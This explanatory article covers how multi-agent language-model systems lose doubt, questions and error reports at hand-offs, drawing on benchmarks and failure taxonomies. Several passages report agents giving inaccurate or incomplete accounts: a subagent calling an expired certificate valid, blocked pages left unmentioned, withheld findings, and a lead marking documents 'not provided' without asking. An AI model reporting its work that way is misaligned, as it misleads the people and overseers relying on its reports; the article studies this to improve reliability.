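# How Uncertainty Is Lost Between Agents in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems

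## How orchestrators delegate work and what a report contains

In a multi-agent language-model system, several instances of a large language model work on one task and exchange messages about it. Each instance is an agent, meaning a model that calls tools such as a web search or a program that opens files, reads the results and chooses its next step. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Each subagent sends the orchestrator a message called a report. The person who set the task normally reads only the orchestrator's final answer.

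Information about a result's reliability can be lost anywhere along this path. A subagent may find thin evidence, or fail to open a page it needed, and return a sentence that doesn't mention the problem. The orchestrator then has only that sentence from which to judge the result.

*Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes five designs for such systems. In the simplest, one agent writes a draft and another checks it against set criteria, sending it back until it passes or the attempts run out. In another, an orchestrator delegates to subagents, each of which does one bounded job and ends. Workers in agent teams instead keep running between assignments and build up knowledge of their area. Agents on a message bus publish events and subscribe to the topics they handle. With shared state, agents read from and write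 to a common store without a coordinator. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example of this last design, in which 1,000 agents used a shared database while reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses. It says the design's weak point is that whatever one subagent learns must pass through the orchestrator before another can use it, and important details often disappear after several such hand-offs. Models are still good at this way of working. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool call, with a well-defined input and output, but struggle when they must interact as long-lived peers. However, a tool call's output has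 no place for uncertainty unless someone designs one.

### One task from brief to answer

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an orchestrator to recommend a supplier, and the recommendation depends on whether one candidate meets a safety standard. The orchestrator delegates that question to a subagent.

*Create custom subagents*, part of Anthropic's manual for the programming tool Claude Code, describes such a hand-off. The orchestrator writes a task message. The subagent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), which contains its own instructions, the task message and usually some standing background files. It does not receive the conversation between the user and the orchestrator, or anything the orchestrator has already read.

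So details can be lost when an orchestrator delegates work as well as when a subagent reports back. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, the orchestrator passed coding work to a subagent in two free-text fields. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew the name of a required data field but never put it in any message. In one case the subagent's code looked for a document under "content", "data" and "b64", but the right name was "file_data", so the finished program never received the contract it had to review. Most of these losses occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The 9.9% is a lower bound because the benchmark counted it as the subagent's mistake if the orchestrator passed on a detail only after the subagent had written the code.

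In the supplier case, the orchestrator gives the subagent a clear enough brief, which is to find out whether the supplier meets the safety standard. The subagent searches the web and finds a certificate on the supplier's site, but the certificate has expired. It tries the public registry of current certificate holders, but the page fails to load. It finds no other evidence. The subagent returns only "The supplier is certified." The orchestrator combines that sentence with other subagents' reports on price and delivery, and tells the manager that the supplier meets the safety standard.

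The expiry date and the failed page load are still in the trace, the full record of what the agents wrote and did. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. But only the subagent's summary goes back to the orchestrator, and the manager would need a reason to look for the file. Claude Code subagents can also start other subagents, up to five levels deep, and then only the top subagent's summary reaches the main conversation.

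*RobotUse* (2026), on agents that operate robots, puts the hand-off into a formula:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus \left(g_i, \rho(h^{(i)})\right)$$

Here $H_i$ is the orchestrator's history before hand-off $i$, $g_i$ is the subgoal it assigns, $h^{(i)}$ is everything the subagent saw and did, and $\rho$ turns that record into a report. The symbol $\oplus$ means "append". The record $h^{(i)}$ enters the orchestrator's history only through $\rho$. In one run of the supplier check, the registry might confirm a valid certificate, while in another the registry page might fail to load. If both runs end in the report "The supplier is certified", no orchestrator, however capable, can use the reports to tell the runs apart. It would have to open the trace or repeat the check.

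Much therefore depends on what $\rho$ keeps. In *RobotUse* the report contains the outcome and the reason for it, a current image of the scene, the choices and revisions the subagent made, and any unresolved issues. The image is useful because the orchestrator can compare it with the subagent's description, whereas a four-word report contains nothing to compare.

### Why reports are short

Subagents' reports are short by design. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the reason as "context rot": a model recalls what is in its context window less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) grows. The architecture contributes to this, because a model relates every token to every other, and $n$ tokens make on the order of $n^2$ pairs. The decline is gradual, and it is smaller in some models than in others. A subagent can keep most of the material out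 of the orchestrator's context window, since it may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

In a customer-support example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, looking up an order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to the context of an agent that is trying to diagnose a technical fault. If a subagent does the lookup, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers making the same point about their research system: "The essence of search is compression". In *MS-Eval*, a benchmark of delegation on 166 office-style tasks, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) also instructed every subagent to return a concise summary.

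The other reason is money. Anthropic found in its own tests that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go towards repeating background in each agent's context, sending messages between agents and summarising results for hand-offs. Anthropic gives no breakdown by task, so the figure is best treated as a rule of thumb, but Ding and colleagues also found that delegation generally raised costs. For the extra cost, most of the open-source models they tried produced better results faster, while the closed-source ones produced worse results. Partly for such reasons, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to fold many of their subagents back into the main agent.

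None of this fully explains the supplier report. The subagent had ample room to include "I found only an expired certificate, and the registry page did not load," which takes fewer than twenty tokens. A more likely cause is that the brief posed a yes-or-no question, and the subagent answered yes. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* tells users to specify what a subagent should return, and a subagent asked for a verdict will tend to give one, whatever the state of the evidence.

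### Doubt, questions and errors

Three different things can go missing between a subagent and its orchestrator, and the supplier report lost all of them.

One is doubt about a result. The subagent said the supplier is certified, but an expired certificate shows only that the supplier was certified until the expiry date. It may or may not be certified now. Changing "was" to "is" removed that doubt. Even if the supplier has renewed and the sentence is true, the orchestrator cannot know that it is relying on a guess. Confidence laundering occurs if the recommendation then earns more trust because it rests on such a clean, well-formed output.

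Another is a question that the subagent should have asked, such as whether a lapsed certificate counts if renewal is under way, or whether somebody could ask the supplier for the current one. The subagent could not settle either point itself, but the manager could settle both with a phone call. The software can make asking harder. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents in Claude Code cannot use the tool for asking the user a question, even if their configuration lists it, so the question has to go through the orchestrator.

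The last is an error that occurred, in this case the failed registry page. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely similar case. The study gave factual questions to single agents that searched the web themselves and to orchestrators that could search only through subagents. In one example, an orchestrator told its subagent to get a GDP growth figure from the World Bank's website. The site's rules on automated visitors blocked the subagent, which did not mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

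Their figures suggest that unreported errors matter. On items where a page returned a "403 Forbidden" error, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate and 52% for those that could choose whether to. Unreported errors may not explain the whole gap, because different items ran into errors in each set-up, and delegation did worse on recent facts anyway, by 9 to 11 percentage points. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that the loss of error visibility may contribute. They also tried telling subagents to report any page they could not open. When delegation was optional, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on the GDP questions from 43% to 51%, still far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70% to 62%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond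 differently.

An orchestrator can also receive an error message presented as a subagent's findings. In Claude Code before version 2.1.199, this could happen when a usage limit or server fault ended the subagent's run.

An unasked question is the hardest of these losses to find in a later investigation. A careful reader of the supplier trace would spot the expiry date and the failed page load, but the trace may not show that the subagent considered asking something and decided against it.

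### Certainty in words and in numbers

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, regardless of how reliable the model that wrote it is. "The supplier is certified" sounds completely sure. Adding a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "unconfirmed" that marks a claim as tentative, would lower its expressed certainty without changing the evidence. Estimated uncertainty is a number that software computes from the model's probabilities, repeated answers, internal states or rating of its own confidence. The two can disagree, since a system may compute a high uncertainty but state the claim without a hedge, or add "possibly" to an answer it always gets right.

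Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. If an agent makes a hundred claims at 80% confidence, about eighty of them should be true. In symbols, with $\hat{p}$ for the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

To measure how far a model falls short, researchers commonly sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and take the weighted average of the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group $B_m$:

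$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This is the expected calibration error, and zero is the best score. It is measured over a set of answers, so no one can tell from the supplier report alone whether the subagent is well calibrated. A good score can also be unhelpful. An agent that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer scores zero, but an orchestrator can't use those numbers to tell which answers are wrong.

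There are three basic ways to get a confidence number out of a language model. The one that needs the least computation uses token probabilities. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate, so multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$. But this probability depends on the wording as well as the model's belief. For example, "is certified" and "holds a certificate" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing.

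Semantic entropy avoids that problem by asking the model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If a share $p(c)$ of the answers has meaning $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between "certified" and "not certified" gives $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

To get a self-rated confidence, the user or orchestrator asks the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. This adds only a line of text and needs no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the rating as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model has been right.

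In the supplier case, any of these numbers could miss the problem. If the subagent runs ten times, the registry page may fail to load every time. If every run then ends in "The supplier is certified", the semantic entropy is 0, although no run found a valid certificate. The numbers also depend on which agent is measured. The subagent has the expired certificate in its context, so its token probabilities might reflect some uncertainty. The orchestrator has only the report, and after the sentence "The supplier is certified", the answer that the supplier meets the standard has a high probability.

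## What is lost when a result is passed on without its uncertainty

Human organisations lose uncertainty in much the same way. March and Simon (1993) call this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. It happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. Suppose a sales office has forty conversations with customers, some eager and some vague, and sends headquarters only a forecast of 9,000 units. Headquarters plans production around that number. It can't check the forecast without the conversations, so it can only decide how far to trust the sales office.

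Some absorption of uncertainty is useful, since headquarters would gain little from forty transcripts. Headquarters can also recover lost uncertainty by calling the sales office, and over the years it learns whose forecasts tend to be too high. An orchestrator often can do neither, because a subagent usually ends once it has reported.

### Why a near-tie looks like a firm decision

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss to the interface between agents, the format in which one component passes its output to the next. Before an agent commits to an output, it has a probability distribution $\pi$ over several candidates. The next component needs a single search query, tool call or answer, so the interface applies a rule $\Phi$ that turns the distribution into one output, $y^* = \Phi(\pi)$, typically the most probable candidate.

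Their example is an agent choosing between three search queries. It might be in either of these states:

$$\pi_1 = (0.95,\ 0.03,\ 0.02) \qquad \pi_2 = (0.36,\ 0.34,\ 0.30)$$

The first query is the most probable in both states, so the search engine receives the same string of text. But the agent had put nearly all its probability on that query in the first state, and 64% on the other two in the second. Shi and colleagues measure the lost uncertainty by the entropy of $\pi$, which is about 0.33 bits for the first state and 1.58 bits for the second, close to the maximum for three options. After the hand-off only one query remains, so the entropy is zero in both cases.

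The next agent could try to assess the risk itself by computing an uncertainty estimate $g(y^*)$ from the output it received. Since $y^*$ is identical in the two cases, $g(y^*)$ is identical too, whatever $g$ is, so the estimate can't distinguish the firm decision from the near-tie. It may still be useful, because a badly worded query can look risky from its text alone.

This is hard to dispute mathematically, but it applies only to estimates that use $y^*$ and nothing else. An orchestrator usually has the original question and other subagents' reports, and it can run the search again. It may then recover some of the information the first agent had, though rerunning the search repeats work. The output can also include more than the answer. If a subagent writes "I chose this query over two others that seemed nearly as good", that is a different $y^*$, and the orchestrator can tell the two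 states apart. The loss therefore depends on what the format allows and what the agent writes.

The entropy of $\pi$ is also only a rough guide to what matters. Three queries might be nearly tied because any of them would find the right page, in which case nothing important is lost. An agent can also be confident in a wrong answer, as the subagent in the supplier case may have been. Shi and colleagues offer the measure only as an illustration.

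They call the misplaced trust that can follow "confidence laundering." A complete request to another program looks ready to run, and a value in a structured field looks as if someone has validated it. Their example is a question about the country where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. A subagent might find both names, be unsure which one is meant, and then report that Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The orchestrator would have no reason to check for a second composer, and a fact-checker who looked up Zimmer's birthplace would find it correct.

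Shi and colleagues also compared several language models in the receiving role, with and without an uncertainty signal attached to the output. Every model was less overconfident with the signal.

### What a reliability label is worth

A simple calculation puts a price on the missing information. Suppose half of a subagent's answers are 95% reliable and the other half are 55% reliable. Acting on a wrong answer costs 10. For a cost of 2, the orchestrator can instead run a check that always settles the matter. If the subagent labels each answer as strong or weak, the orchestrator can compare the expected costs for each kind:

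| What the orchestrator knows | Chance the answer is right | Cost of acting at once | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled strong | 95% | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 2 | Act |
| Labelled weak | 55% | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | 2 | Check |
| No label | 75% | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 2 | Check |

When answers are labeled strong or weak, the receiving agent acts on the strong half and checks the weak half, for an average loss of $(0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25$ per answer. Without labels, every answer looks 75% reliable, and its best option is to check them all, for a loss of 2 per answer. Omitting the labels therefore adds 0.75 to the average loss per answer.

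That figure holds only if the orchestrator recognizes that it can't tell how reliable each report is. If it takes every clean report to be 95% reliable, it will act on all of them, expecting to lose 0.5 each time but losing 2.5 on average. In this example of confidence laundering, losing the label raises the average loss from 1.25 to 2, and misplaced trust raises it to 2.5.

The labels save money here, but an orchestrator that checks every answer lets no wrong ones through. With labels, the orchestrator accepts the strong half unchecked, so one answer in forty is wrong and goes undetected. Using the labels is the right choice only if the cost of 10 covers all the harm a wrong answer does.

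Information theory gives another measure of the label, which is how much it reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Let $C$ stand for correctness and $L$ for the label, and let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability $p$. Then

$$I(C;L) = h(0.75) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[h(0.95) + h(0.55)\bigr] = 0.811 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.286 + 0.993) \approx 0.17 \text{ bits}.$$

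In this case, 0.17 bits of information cuts costs by more than a third, even though a yes-or-no label can carry up to one bit.

The value of the same 0.17 bits depends on the decision. If a check cost 0.4, the orchestrator would check every answer with or without labels, and if it cost 5, it would check none, so the label would save nothing in either case. The label helps only when a check costs between 0.5 and 4.5, and it saves the most, 1 per answer, when a check costs 2.5. The label also has to be accurate. If a fifth of the strong answers are labeled weak and a fifth of the weak ones are labeled strong, the average cost rises from 1.25 to 1.65, which removes more than half the saving.

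### The limit on agents that share the same evidence

Many systems respond to doubtful results by adding agents, such as a critic or a reviewer. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a limit on what this can achieve. They model a multi-agent system as a network in which each agent receives messages, and perhaps some evidence of its own, and sends messages on. The last agent chooses an action $A$. The right answer is $Y$, and a loss function $\ell(A, Y)$ gives the cost of choosing $A$ when the truth is $Y$. All the evidence that enters the system from outside is $E$. The theorem is that, for any such network,

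$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \;\ge\; \inf_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(E),Y)].$$

The right-hand side is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule $\delta$ can achieve using all the evidence directly. This means no arrangement of agents can achieve a lower expected loss than a single ideal decision maker who sees all their evidence.

The proof traces the messages back through the network to show that the final action depends only on the evidence and the agents' random choices. Those choices give no further information about $Y$. For any given evidence, the network therefore amounts to a lottery over actions, and no lottery has a lower expected loss than the best action in it.

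The theorem assumes that the network is finite and has no loops, although a debate with a fixed number of rounds still fits if each round counts as a new set of agents. It also assumes that the agents' randomness carries no hidden information about the answer. Most importantly, it assumes an ideal central decision maker that reads all the evidence and draws exactly the right conclusions from it, which no language model does. Because of context rot, a real single agent with all the evidence may well do worse than a team that divides it, so the theorem doesn't show that one agent is better than several. Ao and colleagues note that reasoning models can improve by using more computation on the same evidence. Extra agents might help for the same reason, by bringing a system closer to the ideal decision maker's performance, but they can't exceed it.

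The limit is tightest when all the agents work from the same material. Ao and colleagues count a common prompt, overlapping retrieved documents and even a shared underlying model as common evidence. If the system receives no other information, designing the network means choosing how to compress that evidence on its way to the final decision. Whether the agents act as planners, workers or critics, the result depends on how much of the evidence is left when the last agent decides.

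New outside evidence, such as the result of a database query, a test run or a fresh web search, enlarges $E$. The best achievable loss is then at least as low as before and often lower. In the supplier case, a critic that rereads "The supplier is certified" can add nothing about the certificate, but one that manages to load the registry page can. New evidence helps only if it isn't redundant, so a second copy of the expired certificate wouldn't help. The theorem still holds, but the limit is now set by the enlarged evidence.

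Ao and colleagues demonstrated the difference with language agents that assigned service appointments. A planner proposed an assignment using only short reports from specialists. Two new reviewers then received the proposal. One had only the same reports, while the other could also request the full records behind them. The planner and the reviewer with only the reports each got five of eight cases right. The reviewer with access to the records got all eight right, after opening an average of 2.25 more records per case. Eight cases are very few, but a calculation supports the result. The decisions based on reports alone were the best that anyone could have made from them, yet they still had a 45% chance of being wrong on average.

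They also derive an exact price for what a message leaves out. Suppose the final agent sees only a message $M$ instead of the full evidence $E$. If it must state probabilities, and the logarithmic score (which punishes confident mistakes heavily) rates them, the extra loss is

$$I(Y; E \mid M),$$

the information that the evidence would still add about the answer for someone who has already read the message. In the example above, $Y$ is whether the subagent's answer is correct, the message is the bare answer and the evidence is the missing label, so the loss is the same 0.17 bits. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the extra loss is the average squared shift in probability. Each label moves the orchestrator's estimate from 75% to 95% or 55%, a shift of 0.2 either way, so the loss is 0.04.

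They also prove that a case should go to a human reviewer when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of the review. The orchestrator in the example follows the same rule when it checks every answer that is less than 80% reliable.

What a report should keep depends on what the orchestrator can look up later. One model that Ao and colleagues analyse has several dedicated resources, each either free or taken, and a backup that could be in any of many places. Suppose there are ten dedicated resources and 1,024 places. A ten-bit report can give the status of all ten resources or the location of the backup, but not both. Suppose also that one later request in 22 needs the backup and the rest ask about one of the ten resources. If the report gives the ten statuses, the orchestrator can respond correctly at once more than 95% of the time, but finding the backup when it is needed may take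 1,023 separate checks. If the report gives the backup's location, the orchestrator is wrong nearly half the time when it must respond at once, but a single check is enough to settle any request. The report with better immediate accuracy can therefore leave the orchestrator with far more checking to do. The problem mostly goes away if the orchestrator can easily open the full record, which is a good reason to give it access to the subagent's trace.

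### How well different signals carry doubt

A system could attach something to an answer to preserve the doubt behind it. Shi and colleagues compared four options in an experiment with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They gave a small open model, Qwen-1.5B, only the question and a web-search tool. The model wrote a query, read the results and answered. They ran this 20 times per question, computed the semantic entropy of the answers, and classed questions with widely varying answers as high-uncertainty.

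A second program then had to determine, for each question, whether the first model had been in a high- or low-uncertainty state. In the simplest condition, it received only the final answer. In the others, it also received a numerical uncertainty score, a description of the uncertainty in words, or a signal taken from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The results use AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen high-uncertainty question above a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

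| What the second program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and description in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state signal | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone predicted the model's uncertainty a little better than guessing, so some doubt shows in what a model writes. Words recovered much more of the uncertainty, and hidden states the most. The questions' official difficulty ratings were no substitute. Of 200 questions at each level, 78% of the easy ones, 82% of the medium and 77% of the hard counted as high-uncertainty, so an orchestrator could not have guessed the model's uncertainty from how hard the question looked.

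The accuracy figures can mislead because about 79% of those questions were high-uncertainty. If the comparison used the same cut-off, a program that labeled every question uncertain would have matched the written descriptions and beaten the numerical scores. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, and it gives the same ranking.

The second program had to predict whether the semantic entropy was high, so a numerical score equal to the semantic entropy would have ranked the questions perfectly. The score used was evidently a weaker estimate, and its poor performance doesn't show that numbers are a bad way to convey doubt. Shi and colleagues have a better argument against relying on a single number: it can't show why a result is risky. An ambiguous question calls for clarification, and thin search results call for another search, but both might produce a score of 0.6. Their experiment doesn't test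 this argument, since the second program only had to say whether uncertainty was high or low.

One agent can pass a hidden-state signal to another in at least three ways. The simplest is to train a small program, called a probe, to turn the hidden states into a risk score, but this reduces them to a single number. Another method turns them into a few artificial "words", strings of numbers that the next model reads along with its normal input. The most complete method passes part of the first model's internal working memory directly to the second. All three need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide, and the last two work only if the second model can use the first model's internal numbers. A person reading the log also couldn't interpret the signal.

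It is also unclear how far the result applies to other systems. Shi and colleagues tested one model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and chose it because its uncertainty varied visibly between questions. They expect that a stronger model might give stable answers to many more questions. Stable answers can still be wrong, and the experiment measured whether a signal revealed instability, not whether it revealed errors. No orchestrator used the signals to decide what to check, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong answers they would prevent.

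### Doubt that never reaches the page

Words did fairly well in that comparison, and they are the only one of these signals that any agent can already send. But they can pass on doubt only if a model uses them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. Earlier studies had compared models' hedges with what people take those words to mean. Liu and Cohan set an easier test, which required only that each model be consistent in its own use of hedges. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was quite sure, an orchestrator could still learn to read the word correctly.

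The models were told to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by having it answer the same question several more times and having another model judge whether each new answer contradicted the sentence. If one in five did, the confidence was 0.8. Each hedge's value for a given model and dataset was the average confidence across all sentences containing that hedge.

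Within one dataset, the values were fairly stable. Liu and Cohan used each hedge's value to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge, and the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied values from one dataset to another, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. An orchestrator that has learned what a subagent means by "probably" in one kind of task can't safely assume it means the same in another.

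The values also lay close together within each dataset, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their average, although the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. So the models' choice of hedge did little to show when they were very unsure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across datasets, 0.12, but this may be partly because the values of its hedges were among the closest together. The error is small when every hedge has nearly the same value and that value changes little between tasks.

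For most models, the order of hedges from least to most confident was similar across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and much less from the choice between "likely" and "possibly". The average rank correlation for most models was 0.68 or higher (1 would mean an identical order) when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the hedges. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For the small Qwen3-1.7B it barely changed, at 0.78.

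The models are older than today's best, and sampled answers measure a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Still, the results suggest that an orchestrator should give more weight to whether a subagent hedged than to which hedge it chose. That might be enough in the cost example above, because the orchestrator only needed to sort answers into strong and weak. A system that must choose between several levels of checking would need finer distinctions, which most of these models did not reliably express in words, even before another agent could shorten or rewrite the report.

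## Questions not asked and errors not reported

A subagent can leave a doubt out of its report, skip a question it should have asked, or not mention that a tool failed. The orchestrator then lacks even the warning that a vague hedge would give. To find out how often this happens, researchers read the traces of many runs and label what went wrong. The best-known attempt is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025.

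### How experts and a model labelled the traces

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started with 150 traces from five open-source systems that write software, solve maths problems or operate apps. Six experts read them without a predefined list of failures. They noted what went wrong, grouped similar notes, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then tested the list of failure types on 15 of the traces, five at a time. They labelled each batch independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions before starting the next.

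By the end, their agreement had reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck. If two labellers agree on a share $p_o$ of the labels, and chance alone would produce agreement on a share $p_e$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The finished taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups, which cover system design, misalignment between agents, and checking results.

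OpenAI's o1 model then labelled a much larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems, using the definitions and some labelled examples. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Those two figures imply that chance would have produced agreement on about 74% of labels, because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it marked were not on the experts' list. Human annotators later applied the taxonomy to traces from two further systems and reached a kappa of 0.79.

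Five of the failure modes concern unasked questions, unshared information or unchecked results. Their shares in the third version of the paper are as follows (secondary accounts sometimes give other numbers):

| Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete data and doesn't request more | 6.80% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that could affect another agent's decisions and doesn't share it | 0.85% |
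| Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met their goal | 6.20% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checks on a result | 8.20% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check a result but fail to validate something crucial | 9.10% |

The shares for the 14 modes add up to 100% even though a single trace can have several labels, so they are evidently shares of all labelled failures, not of traces. The 0.85% is therefore not the share of runs in which agents withheld information. Some raw counts give a better idea of the rate per run. Of 400 runs of two programming systems with open models, o1 labelled 36 with a failure to ask, two with withheld information, and 189 with missing or incomplete verification.

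### Information that one agent had and another needed

One case involves both an unasked question and an unshared fact. Cemri and colleagues built a team of agents for AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that includes email, a music player and a phone. Each agent operated one app and could read that app's documentation. A supervisor received the user's request and held the user's personal details and passwords.

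Logging in therefore required knowledge from two agents. The phone agent could read the username format the app required, and the supervisor had the details to fill it in. The phone agent never passed on the format, and the supervisor didn't ask for it even as repeated logins failed. The team never completed the task.

The app agents had instructions to ask the supervisor for clarification whenever they needed it. That did not help here, because the phone agent had to provide a fact without being asked, and it could do so only if it inferred the supervisor lacked it. Cemri and colleagues see this as a general weakness. They think agents often fail to infer what information other agents need, and that a standard message format won't fix this.

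In another run on the same system, the user wanted a five-star rating for every song in their Spotify playlists. The Spotify agent asked for an access token, a temporary key that an app issues after login. The supervisor looked for one among the stored passwords and used a password as the token. Asking where tokens come from might have prevented the mistake.

The figure of 0.85% for withheld information is probably too low for the purposes of this subject, because similar behaviour can get a different label. HyperAgent is a system that fixes software bugs, and its planner sends a "navigator" agent to read the code. Cemri and colleagues describe three runs in which the navigator thought of a fix and did not tell the planner:

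- In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the navigator sent only code snippets. The label was information withholding.
- In a run on the code checker Pylint, the navigator identified the cause of the bug and wrote out a correction, then reported only where the relevant code was. The label was a mismatch between reasoning and action, a mode that makes up 13.2% of all failures.
- In another Matplotlib run, the labels were repeated steps, a conversation reset and disobeying a role.

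An unknown part of that 13.2% therefore also consists of findings that never reached the orchestrator.

Withheld information may be especially harmful. When o1 labelled runs of two programming systems without access to their outcomes, it found withholding in 5.0% and 5.6% of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones. Poor verification, by contrast, was common in successful runs too. But o1 labelled only 30 runs of each system, so each withholding percentage probably represents one run.

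These results all come from models that are now old, most often GPT-4o but also others such as GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and small open models. Current models may be much less likely to mistake a password for a token. Three studies from October 2026 tested newer models and other kinds of team.

### Calling a document missing without asking for it

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, tested agents built on 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and worked in a sealed environment, with documents and tools that the others could not see. Agents could look each other up in a directory and send messages. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios.

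Nearly half of the scenarios are legal tasks in which all the agents have the same goal. A lead agent must write a document, and up to four specialists hold some of the files it needs. This setup is close to an orchestrator with subagents, except that the specialists already have the information and the lead has to ask for it.

An agent that lacks information often doesn't ask the agents that have it. In one antitrust case, the lead agent had to compare different calculations of a company's market share. Its memo listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data as "not reviewed because not provided". A technical specialist had the report and a financial analyst had the spreadsheet, but the lead had contacted neither. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this a "confident false missing".

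The memo's statement is partly true but misleading. Nobody had given the lead the report, and the memo did disclose a gap. But a lawyer reading the memo would probably conclude that the client had failed to supply the report, when a single message would have been enough to get it. The memo still passed 75% of the grader's criteria, because most of them depended on what the lead could write from its own files.

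Whether the lead asked depended heavily on the wording of its task. It usually contacted the specialists if the task named the documents they held, but often contacted nobody if it had to notice the gap on its own. Leads built on Claude sometimes wrote down a reason for not asking, such as that the other agents had "no role in this deliverable". In 46 runs, leads built on OpenAI's Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents.

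A lead can also ask questions but finish before all the answers arrive. In another run of the antitrust case, the lead contacted two of its three specialists and filed its memo after hearing from one. The specialist with the expert report was still waiting for a reply from a colleague, and its assessment never reached the lead. The memo passed 95% of the criteria. Early filing was more common in larger teams, where more requests were outstanding at once.

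Sometimes an agent reports a problem but describes it wrongly. In one scenario, a team had to find the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent could reach the internet. Its built-in tool for opening web pages rejected two requests. The agent told the others that it had no web access and suggested that they ask two colleagues, neither of whom had it. In another run, an agent in the same position fetched the page with a command-line program and got the answer. An accurate report would have been that one tool had failed and the first agent had not tried any others.

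Such mistakes were unlikely to be found, because no agent in the collection checked another agent's factual claim against a source. But some agents did disclose what material they lacked or where it came from. One specialist began its reply by noting that it had only one document, then listed five others that it did not have. One lead stated which of its materials had come from other agents and which agents had supplied them.

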